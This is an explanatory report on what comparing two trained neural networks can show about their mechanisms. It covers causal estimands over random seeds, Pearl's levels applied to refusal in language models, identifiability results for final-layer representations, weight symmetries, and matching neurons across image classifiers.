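# What comparing two trained neural networks can show about their mechanisms

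## What is compared, and what a causal conclusion would be

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs on a body of data score better against some objective. Nobody specifies how the trained network should do its job, so researchers who want to know how it works have to look inside. One common method is to compare two networks, such as a language model before and after safety training, or two image classifiers that started from different random numbers. Researchers find an internal difference between them, then conclude that the training produced it or that it explains why the two networks behave differently.

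Comparing two networks can provide information that examining one cannot. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who examines only the updated version of a model may find a feature that drives its outputs, but cannot tell whether the update introduced it or the older version already had it. They also argue that this now matters to regulators, because the EU AI Act and similar laws require providers to document what a substantial modification changed. Whether comparing two networks can answer such a question depends on the exact conclusion being drawn and on what else differed between them.

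### Layers, recipes and runs

Most modern networks consist of layers that run one after another. The input is a list of numbers, each layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last list is the output. The numbers in between are called activations. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), layer l computes aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where a₀ is the input. A layer's representation is the activation lists it produces for a chosen set of inputs. A mechanism is the internal parts of a network, and their interactions, that produce a given behaviour.

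Researchers test parts of a trained network mainly by ablation and patching. Ablation means removing or neutralising a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and measuring how the output changes. Patching means overwriting an activation with one from the same network on another input, or from another network. *Specialist Mediators* (2026), for example, runs two models on the same input and replaces selected activations in one with the corresponding activations from the other.

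Neither operation involves training. A recipe is everything the experimenter fixes about training: data, objective, architecture, number of steps, and settings such as the learning rate. Some writers include the random seed in the recipe, but this report leaves it out to make chance easier to discuss. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and so sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A run is one execution of a recipe, and it produces one trained network. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller and narrower body of data.

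Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) write in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that a checkpoint, or saved network, is "one sample from a recipe." People who publish networks rarely treat them that way. Choi and colleagues read the documentation of 198 fine-tuned language models, chosen at random from a pool of widely downloaded ones. The documentation listed a fixed seed for 110 models (the number 42 for 92 of them), but it reported results from more than one run for only three. So a researcher who downloads two published models and compares them almost always has only one sample from each recipe.

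### Four kinds of pair

The simplest pair is two networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Any contrast, meaning a measured difference between two trained networks, then comes from chance in training, so these pairs are a natural baseline for judging contrasts in all other pairs.

When two networks are trained with different recipes, the experimenter has deliberately changed something in the training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of adding mathematical text to the training data to see whether this affects reasoning scores. The experimenter trains one network with the added text and one without it.

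A fine-tuned network starts from its base model's weights, so a given position in one usually still has a recognisable counterpart in the other. But the pair lacks a control that went through the same amount of extra training on something irrelevant. Without one, a difference between the two may reflect fine-tuning in general, so Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for placebo controls that separate the effect of a particular intervention from generic drift. Researchers also often use fine-tuning as a substitute for a change that would take too much compute to make from scratch, and the substitute can have a different effect. König and colleagues give the example of privacy. Fine-tuning experiments typically pass over the private data several times, whereas pretraining, the long first phase of a language model's training, often passes over it once and early. Repetition increases memorisation, so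 the fine-tuning experiments tend to overstate how much of that data a model would leak.

Two networks with different architectures are the least closely matched pair. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network, for example, have no obvious layer-by-layer correspondence. Using the same random seed for both does not give them the same starting weights either, because they have different sets of weights to initialize.

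### Three causal questions

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on examples of refusing harmful requests. The new model refuses more often. Layer 10 now has visibly different activations, and ablating layer 10 makes refusals drop. It is tempting to write that fine-tuning installed a refusal mechanism in layer 10. That sentence runs together answers to three questions:

- The *training question*: did the training change cause the internal difference?
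- The *component question*: does the internal part cause the behaviour within one network?
- The *mediation question*: does the internal difference carry the training change's effect on the behaviour?

The answers to the training question and the component question can both be yes while the answer to the mediation question is no. Suppose part P of a toy network writes two numbers, p₁ and p₂, and part Q writes a number q. Later layers compute a refusal score of p₁ + q and do not use p₂. In the base network, p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and q = 0, so the score is 1. Fine-tuning changes p₂ to 3 and q to 2 but leaves p₁ unchanged, so the score rises to 3.

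Suppose fine-tuning changes P on every seed, and ablating P lowers the refusal score by 1 in either network. Copying P's output from the fine-tuned network into the base network still leaves the score at 1. Fine-tuning therefore changed some property of P other than the one that affects refusal, and the whole rise in the score from 1 to 3 came through Q.

In this toy example, P is too coarse a unit, and a careful researcher would have looked at p₁ and p₂ separately. But a finer division does not always help. Fine-tuning might change a single number only on French prompts, while that number influences refusal only on English ones. Averaged over all prompts, fine-tuning changes the number and the number affects refusal, yet none of fine-tuning's effect on refusal goes through the number.

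The distinction also shows why some common claims are overstated. A score that locates where two networks diverge doesn't answer the component question, because the divergent layer may have no effect on the behaviour. Finding a changed feature that does influence the output may still not answer the training question, because any other fine-tuning might have changed that feature too. Ciaperoni and colleagues make both criticisms of existing comparison methods.

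### Mill's method of difference

Most comparisons rely on reasoning that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century and called the method of difference. The method compares an instance in which a phenomenon occurs with one in which it does not. If the two "have every circumstance in common save one", then that circumstance either results from the phenomenon, causes it, or is a necessary part of what causes it. In Mill's example, a bird is taken from its cage and plunged into carbonic acid gas, where it suffocates. Nothing else has had time to change, so the gas is the cause. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, reads the method as an almost exact statement of what a causal effect is.

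Two trained networks rarely differ in only one circumstance, as Mill's method of difference requires, even though the experimenter controls the data, the code and the random numbers. Adding mathematical text to the training data, for example, means either training for more steps or removing other text. It also changes the list of examples to be shuffled, so even with the same seed the old examples will generally arrive in a new order. Changing only the seed also changes several things at once, because the seed sets the starting weights, the data order and often other random choices during training. Choi and colleagues note that even the same seed can give a different model on other hardware or with other library versions.

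Published models are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody controlled how they differ. Newer architectures need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also come to choose training data that resemble the benchmarks more closely. Architecture and data have changed together, so the improvement may be partly due to the data. König and colleagues call calendar time a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and they stress that observational data alone cannot rule out such confounding.

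Holland also criticizes Mill for never seriously considering variation between units, which matters even when the experimenter changes exactly one thing. Birds respond to carbonic acid in much the same way, but two runs of the same training recipe may not be much alike.

### The effect of a training change, averaged over seeds

Holland sets out a framework for dealing with variation, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Every unit has two potential outcomes, the value it would show under the treatment and the value it would show under the control. The causal effect on that unit is the difference between them. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who could spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one. The child takes only one, so nobody sees both test scores. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways around it.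 A scientist can assume that units are alike and compare one with another, or can estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each unit.

For training runs, the unit is a seed. Let M be some internal quantity that a researcher can measure in a single network, such as the share of harmful prompts on which ablating layer 10 turns a refusal into an answer. Write M(A, s) for its value after running recipe A with seed s. The effect of switching from recipe A to recipe B is then

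effect = average over seeds s of [ M(B, s) − M(A, s) ].

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise defines training effects as expectations over seeds with the rest of the recipe held fixed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which is about simulators that involve learning, gives the corresponding estimate, which is found by running both conditions on each of n seeds and averaging the n differences.

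Networks have an advantage over fourth-graders here. An experimenter can run recipe A on seed 1, go back, and run recipe B on seed 1, so both potential outcomes are open to view. It is easy to think that this disposes of the problem and that one carefully matched pair is enough. What the pair reveals is the difference at one seed, and that difference may itself vary from seed to seed. One pair is one draw from a distribution of differences. Invented numbers show how badly a single draw can mislead:

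| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| Recipe B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.475 |
| B minus A | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

A researcher who trained only the first pair would conclude that recipe B makes refusal depend more on layer 10, and one who trained only the second pair would conclude the opposite. If these two seeds were the whole population, the average effect would be exactly zero. If the population includes more seeds, zero is only an estimate, and a poor one from two pairs. Comparing across seeds doesn't settle the direction of the effect either, since B on seed 1 against A on seed 2 gives −0.03, and B on seed 2 against A on seed 1 gives +0.03.

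*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an instance of this mistake in its own research. The team had been writing that recipe A scored x and recipe B scored y, so B was worse. They then realized that this inference assumed a second run of A would score x again, which they had never checked. They concluded that varying the seed was the required control condition.

Holland warns that when effects vary widely between units, the average effect may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however precisely it is known. Choi and colleagues show a recipe whose mean score falls between a large group of good runs and a smaller group of failed ones, where there are almost no runs. A developer choosing between recipes wants the average or, better, the whole distribution, but an auditor of one released model wants to know about that model. For the auditor, the difference of +0.12 on seed 1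 shows what changing the recipe did on that seed.

### Estimands, identifiability and Pearl's levels

The developer and the auditor have different *estimands*. Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An estimand is *identifiable* when the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes its value. Often the evidence only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with any available observation or experiment. For example, if we can measure only x + y, the sum is identifiable but x is not, however precisely we measure the sum.

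The evidence needed depends on the kind of question. Joshi and colleagues sort questions into the three levels defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal in a language model.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and checks whether a layer's representation h predicts refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both h and the refusal, and h would still predict refusal.

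At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h′, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. The word "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer alters refusal under the test conditions. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may be able to produce the same change. It also does not show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

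The counterfactual level concerns a particular case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a certain prompt, we might ask what change to the activations *would have* made the model refuse it. The answer holds for that one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the network works. Running the edit is easy, since anyone can load the same network and enter the same prompt. This level is the hardest because it is difficult to say what should stay fixed while one part changes, and whether the edited state resembles anything the network would reach by itself.

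Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so part of the gap may only reflect conventional wording. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state the assumptions their claims depend on. Activation patching, for example, supports a claim about a circuit only if the patched components account for all the causal pathways and the patch does not activate a dormant parallel one. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section setting out such assumptions. They report the same for a sample of thirty, but coders judged those papers from their titles and abstracts, which are weak evidence of what a paper leaves out.

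Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's levels to a single network. Comparing two networks allows interventions in two places. Answering the training question requires intervening on the training recipe and doing new runs, while answering the component question requires intervening on activations inside a trained network. The mediation question requires both interventions at once, and its estimand is a counterfactual.

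Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define the indirect effect in the standard way. Let Y(t, m) be the outcome under treatment t when the intermediate variable, the mediator, has the value m. The indirect effect is the change in Y when the mediator moves from the value it would have under the control to the value it would have under the treatment, with the treatment held fixed. In the toy network above, this means replacing the base network's P with the fine-tuned network's and changing nothing else. The score stays at 1, so the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect accounts for the entire rise of 2.

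With human subjects this quantity is very hard to determine. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people read a news story about immigration, with the immigrant's ethnicity and the tone of the story set at random. Those who saw a Latino man and a negative story were both the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. Randomising the story cannot show whether it affected their opinions through anxiety. For yes-or-no variables, Imai and colleagues prove that such data can never rule out an average indirect effect of zero. Randomising anxiety as well would not be enough, because nobody observes how a person given one story would respond with the exact level of anxiety that the other story would have caused in them.

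With networks, a researcher can record P's activations in the fine-tuned model and write them into the base model on the same input. *Specialist Mediators* does this to measure how much of the fine-tuned model's advantage carries over. Researchers can therefore try to compute the estimand, which they cannot do for people. Imai and colleagues' condition for any manipulation of a mediator still applies: it must affect the outcome only through the mediator's value. The activations must also mean the same thing in both networks, which is not guaranteed when the networks were trained from different seeds.

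## Theory: networks that compute the same function with different internals

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still differ in almost all their weights and activations. A change in the training recipe may have caused such a difference, but the difference cannot explain a change in behaviour, because the two networks behave identically. For some layers, mathematicians can list the internal differences that have no effect on the output and prove that the list is complete.

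### Changes that cancel out

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y = 4h₁ + h₂

On the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (2, 4) and the output is 8 + 4 = 12. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the activations to (4, 2) but leaves the output at 12. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ orderings that all compute the same function. Nothing in the training recipe favours one ordering, so neuron 17 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 17 in a run with a different seed.

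Rescaling a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. Multiplying the weights into the first neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises its activation from 2 to 20 and lowers its outgoing weight from 4 to 0.4, so it still contributes 8. Ablating the neuron lowers the output by 8 in both networks, so it is equally important in both, even though it is ten times as active in the rescaled one. But copying the activation of 20 into the original network gives an output of 80 + 4 = 84 instead of 12. Patching between two networks that compute the same function can therefore produce a huge effect just because their activations are on different scales.

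Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use several further changes of this sort. One duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. In the example, each copy of the first neuron would get an outgoing weight of 2. The output would stay at 12, but ablating one copy would lower it by 4 instead of 8. So networks that compute the same function can also give different ablation results, which is one reason circuit explanations are not unique. Another change adds weights that respond only to input directions absent from the data. The two networks then produce the same outputs on all the data but may produce different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

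Where two linear maps follow each other with no ReLU between them, there is far more freedom. If a network computes W₂W₁x, then for any invertible matrix Q

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The invertible matrix Q can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden representation, and the next layer undoes the change. A ReLU between the two layers rules out most of these changes. Suppose the hidden values are (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). If Q first rotates (1, −1) by 45 degrees, the result is (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation no longer cancels.

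### The last layer before the softmax

Language models have a pair of linear steps at the very end. After reading a text x, the model has a final representation f(x). It also holds a vector g(y) for each token y (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′.

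A text vector f = (1, 2) and a token vector g = (3, 1) give a score of 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Multiplying f by the matrix A = diag(2, ½) gives (2, 1), and multiplying g by the inverse transpose of A, diag(½, 2), gives (1.5, 2). The score is still 2·1.5 + 1·2 = 5. The same cancellation works for any invertible A, so if the model applies A to every text vector and its inverse transpose to every token vector, no probability changes.

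Applying A does change the geometry, though. A second text's representation, (2, −1), is at right angles to the first's, (1, 2). After applying A, they become (4, −0.5) and (2, 1), which are about 34 degrees apart. Measuring similarity by angle would therefore make the texts look unrelated in one model and fairly similar in the other, although both models compute the same function. Similarity scores differ in which of these changes they ignore. CKA, for example, ignores rotations but not stretches like this one.

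Could anything other than an invertible matrix relate the two representations? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that the answer is no, under three assumptions:

- Both models have the softmax form above, with final representations of the same dimension M.
- They give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and labels.
- The labels are diverse enough: there are M pairs of labels whose differences g(y) − g(y′) are linearly independent, in each model.

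Then f′(x) = A f(x) for a single invertible matrix A, whatever the input. The property is called linear identifiability, and the proof is short. In the ratio of two labels' probabilities the denominators cancel, so taking logarithms leaves

(g(y) − g(y′))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y′))·f′(x),

where g′ and f′ belong to the second model. Collecting M such equations gives Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the difference vectors. Diversity makes both matrices invertible, and they depend only on the labels, so one matrix relates the two representations for every x.

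The diversity assumption requires at least M + 1 labels, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. GPT-2, an early language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens as labels and a representation of around a thousand dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final representation has too few. The differences between its ten label vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the representation can vary freely in the other 503 without changing any probability.

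The theorem also covers only the final representation. It doesn't restrict how the earlier layers compute f, and those layers may even have different architectures. Roeder and colleagues compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of vectors most correlated. The mean correlation is 1 if each set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The last layers correlated much more closely across the four models than three earlier layers did, as the theorem would suggest. This is only a loose test, because the four models differ in dimension and in their outputs. In smaller experiments on image patches, linear similarity between runs rose with more training, more data and wider networks.

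### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem's practical value depends on whether nearly equal outputs give nearly linearly related representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee this when closeness is measured in the usual way.

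The usual way is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of

Σ p(y | x) · log[ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ], summing over labels y.

Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model, up to a constant. The divergence weights each label's difference in log-probability by the label's probability, so disagreement about unlikely labels barely changes it. Suppose two models agree that a picture is almost certainly a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a trillion, and the other has these reversed. The log-probabilities of both labels differ by 13.8, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000014.

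The proof exploits this weakness. In two dimensions, the construction goes as follows:

1. Space the label vectors g(y) evenly around a circle of radius ρ.
2. Place each input's representation f(x) so that it points closest to the vector of its own label.
3. Build a second model by shuffling the labels around the circle, moving each cluster of inputs along with its label.
4. Increase ρ while leaving the representations f(x) and f′(x) where they are.

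Both models pick the same label for every input. As ρ grows, the probability each gives that label approaches 1, so the KL divergence between the models tends to zero. The representations do not change with ρ, and for a suitable shuffle, no linear map takes one model's representations to the other's. An invertible linear map of the plane either keeps or reverses the order of directions around the origin, so it cannot turn the order cat, dog, ship, truck into cat, ship, dog, truck.

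Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. The table also includes their alternative distance between distributions, the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance.

| Radius ρ | KL divergence | LLV distance | Mean CCA of representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

Two models trained on data with one label per input can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Matching two networks on loss or accuracy before comparing their internals doesn't rule out this difference.

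The LLV distance works on log-probabilities, where unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. Choose a reference label y₀, and let s(y) be the standard deviation over inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). Let s′(y) be the same quantity for the second model. The main ingredient is the standard deviation over inputs of

log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y),

for whichever label makes it largest. The full definition adds the corresponding term for y₀, repeats the calculation with inputs and labels exchanged, and includes a lightly weighted comparison of s and s′. The distance is the largest of all these terms.

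If the LLV distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is their dimension. The dissimilarity score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 when two sets of vectors match after a rotation and a separate rescaling of each coordinate. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two sides of the bound are also more closely related than they seem, because the score compares Lᵀf(x) with L′ᵀf′(x), and by the softmax formula the entries of these vectors are differences of log-probabilities. Recovering f requires inverting L, which magnifies errors if the label vectors hardly differ in some direction.

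Networks can also differ internally after ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made the final representations two-dimensional so that they could plot them. The clusters for "automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten networks, as were "cat" and "dog", but "airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five. The truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one network and between automobile and horse in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55.

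The shuffled clusters look like the construction in the proof. However, the KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.13, larger than in any row of the table above. The networks performed equally well, but their outputs were not nearly equal, so they are not a natural example of the theorem. The bound is also uninformative here, because at an LLV distance of about 1.55 it limits dissimilarity only to 6.2, and dissimilarity cannot exceed 1.

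A second experiment gives some reason for optimism. It compared networks trained on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons per layer and keeping the networks with over 90% accuracy. In wider networks, both the LLV distance and the dissimilarity of representations were smaller on average and varied less between seeds. This may not hold for large language models, since these networks had three layers and two-dimensional representations.

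The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), replaces the LLV distance with a simpler one, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits after centring. A small logit distance also guarantees a high mean CCA. A small enough KL divergence does too, but only if every label always has a probability of at least some τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

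The difference matters in distillation, where a student network is trained to imitate a teacher's outputs. On an artificial dataset, the teacher and all students reached 99.9% accuracy, but students trained on KL divergence had a mean CCA with the teacher of 0.58, against 0.999 for students trained on logits. On bird pictures, the KL students classified the species well, but a linear classifier applied to their representations could barely identify attributes such as crest colour, which were easy to identify from the teacher's representation. Part of the gap may come from how well each objective trains, because on both datasets the logit students ended up closer to the teacher even when measured by KL divergence. Still, comparing the KL students with the teacher would have suggested that a concept was missing from them, even though they classified the species well.

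### Linear networks and robustness to noise

Braun and colleagues study a network with two linear layers, y = W₂W₁x. It is too simple for most practical purposes, but they can write down every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task optimally. They describe the hidden layer by a table of dot products between the representations of each pair of inputs. Rotating the representation leaves this table unchanged, so such tables are commonly used to compare networks.

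For most solutions the table is almost arbitrary. In one task, where the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, they chose optimal weights that make the hidden representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, changing W₂ alone alters the function but leaves the hidden layer unchanged. They then tested a popular way of comparing networks, which uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which type of solution the networks had, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

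Activations can be made to form a picture in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then adjusted it until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the whole training set stayed the same.

Ordinary training doesn't produce hidden layers as arbitrary as the elephant example, so something must narrow down the solutions. Requiring good performance on new data doesn't, because for any second dataset, the linear networks that do best on it still include some with almost arbitrary hidden layers. Requiring robustness to input noise doesn't either, because the noise raises the expected loss by an amount that depends only on the product W₂W₁, not on how that product is split between the two layers.

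Noise in the weights, by contrast, can remove the freedom to rescale them. Consider a single hidden neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ whose product must be 4, and an input of 1. If the weights have small random errors e₁ and e₂, the output becomes (w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂), so w₂ multiplies the error in w₁ and w₁ multiplies the error in w₂. The expected squared error in the output grows with w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for weights of 1 and 4, in either order, and 8 for weights of 2 and 2. Only (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are optimal, so only a choice of sign remains.

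In larger linear networks, solutions that are robust to weight noise differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, so the training data determine the whole table of dot products. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on MNIST. Versions with rescaled, duplicated or idle neurons computed the same function as the originals, but their accuracy fell faster with noise added to the weights.

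Training may favour robust solutions even when it isn't designed to, since gradient descent often leads to small weights. Minimising the total size of the weights and minimising sensitivity to weight noise each give a unique table, but the two tables differ for the same function unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally varied. A researcher who changes only the regularisation, the part of a recipe that penalises large weights, could therefore find a consistent representational difference on every seed. The change in recipe would have caused this difference, but the difference would have no effect on behaviour.

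### When single neurons are special

A basis is a set of directions used to describe a representation, and the obvious choice is one direction per neuron. A basis is *privileged* if the architecture or training treats its directions differently from others. In a hidden layer with ReLUs, the neuron basis is privileged because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a general rotation would change the function. This gives researchers a reason to look at individual neurons there, but it doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents one thing or that two networks have matching neurons.

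In the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the individual coordinates have no more meaning for the function than any other directions. The stream is a running vector that each layer reads through one matrix and adds to through another. If R is a rotation, we can replace every writing matrix W by RW and every reading matrix V by VRᵀ without changing the function. The stream h becomes Rh, and each layer reads VRᵀRh = Vh, as before. Most transformers also normalise the stream before reading it. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so dividing by that length works the same way in rotated coordinates, and neighbouring matrices can absorb the other steps. A stretch would not cancel, since it changes the length.

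The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can still make some coordinates special. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so if the starting weights are rotated in a way that preserves the network's function, the whole course of training rotates with them. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent changes the first coordinate three times as much as the second, but Adam changes both equally. In rotated coordinates where the same gradient lies along one axis, Adam would move exactly along the gradient. The result of training can therefore depend on the choice of axes even where the finished function does not.

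*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different kinds of alignment match the representations of two separately trained networks. The errors below are relative to the overall spread of the representations.

| Pair | Best reordering of coordinates | Best rotation and overall scaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
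| Two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

A rotation can do everything a reordering can, so some improvement from the first column to the second was inevitable. But if the coordinates had matched one for one, reordering should have done nearly as well as rotation, and for the image classifiers its error was almost twice as large. Independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which activations vary independently, closed only 25% of the gap for Pythia and 40% for ResNet-18, but it did so without fitting one network to the other. The statistics of the activations can therefore distinguish certain axes even when the architecture doesn't.

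### What the outputs leave fixed

Some changes to a network's internals cancel out and leave its function the same, so the properties they alter can't be identified from the function. Only in a few cases has anyone proved that a property is identifiable, which requires showing that every change that alters the property also alters the function.

| Representation | Changes known to leave the outputs alone | Proof that there are no others |
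|---|---|---|
| Final layer before a softmax | Any invertible linear map | Yes, given exactly equal outputs and diverse labels |
| Hidden layer of a two-layer linear network | Almost any change, or only rotations and reflections if the network must resist weight noise | Yes |
| Hidden ReLU layer | Reordering, positive rescaling, duplicate and idle neurons | Only in settings where one network learns to copy another |
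| Residual stream | Rotations and reflections | Not in general |

Linear identifiability still leaves much to compare in the final layer, because the same concepts are linearly readable in both networks. If a linear classifier with weights w can read a concept from f(x), one with weights A⁻ᵀw can read it equally well from Af(x). However, the direction that encodes a concept, and its angle to the directions of other concepts, can differ between the networks.

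Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If the network's outputs are identifiable, and the map from a given layer to the output nearly preserves distances, then that layer's representation is nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where 1 + L bounds the factor by which the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. The square root is already 0.14 when L = 0.01, and it reaches 1.73 when L = 1. They note that the condition on distances is hard to test. It is also hard for classifiers to meet, because their later layers have to map many different pictures of a cat to nearly the same output.

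Real pairs of networks also differ in function, at least slightly, and symmetries cannot explain that difference. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five networks on MNIST from different seeds and rotated their final representations into alignment. They then applied each network's output layer to the others' activations and recorded its average scores for each digit. From these scores they identified the right network in all 20 ordered pairs, using different images for the reference and the test (p = 0.0083, the lowest value possible with five networks). So the runs had stable differences that rotation did not remove. The experiment tests only whether such a difference can be detected, which Truong and Phan distinguish from transplanting it into another network and from showing that it keeps influencing that network's behaviour.

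## Matching individual neurons and features across networks

Training can put equivalent neurons in different positions in two networks, so comparing them requires first working out which ones correspond. The usual method is to run both networks on the same inputs, record every neuron's activations, and correlate each neuron in one network with each neuron in the other. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the matching because the method compares every pair, and rescaling them doesn't because correlation ignores a neuron's average level and scale.

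The correlations form a table, and there are two common ways of reading partners off it. Here is an invented one for two networks with three neurons each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If we match each neuron in A to the neuron in B it correlates with most, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and A3 is matched to B2. If no two neurons can share a partner, the matching with the highest total correlation is A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2. The Hungarian algorithm finds such a matching without trying them all. A2's correlation with its partner is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second, so the choice of rule can determine whether A2 looks like a neuron that both networks have or one that only A has.

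### Neurons in four image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) applied both rules to four image classifiers. All four used a slightly modified AlexNet architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, while for others the best correlation was about 0.3. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave similar matches.

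Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network represents faces with six units and another with five, a one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner, even though the two groups may span the same subspace. (A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by combining some given directions.)

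They tested this idea by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units out of 96 predicted each target unit with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units out of 256 gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but use different individual directions within them.

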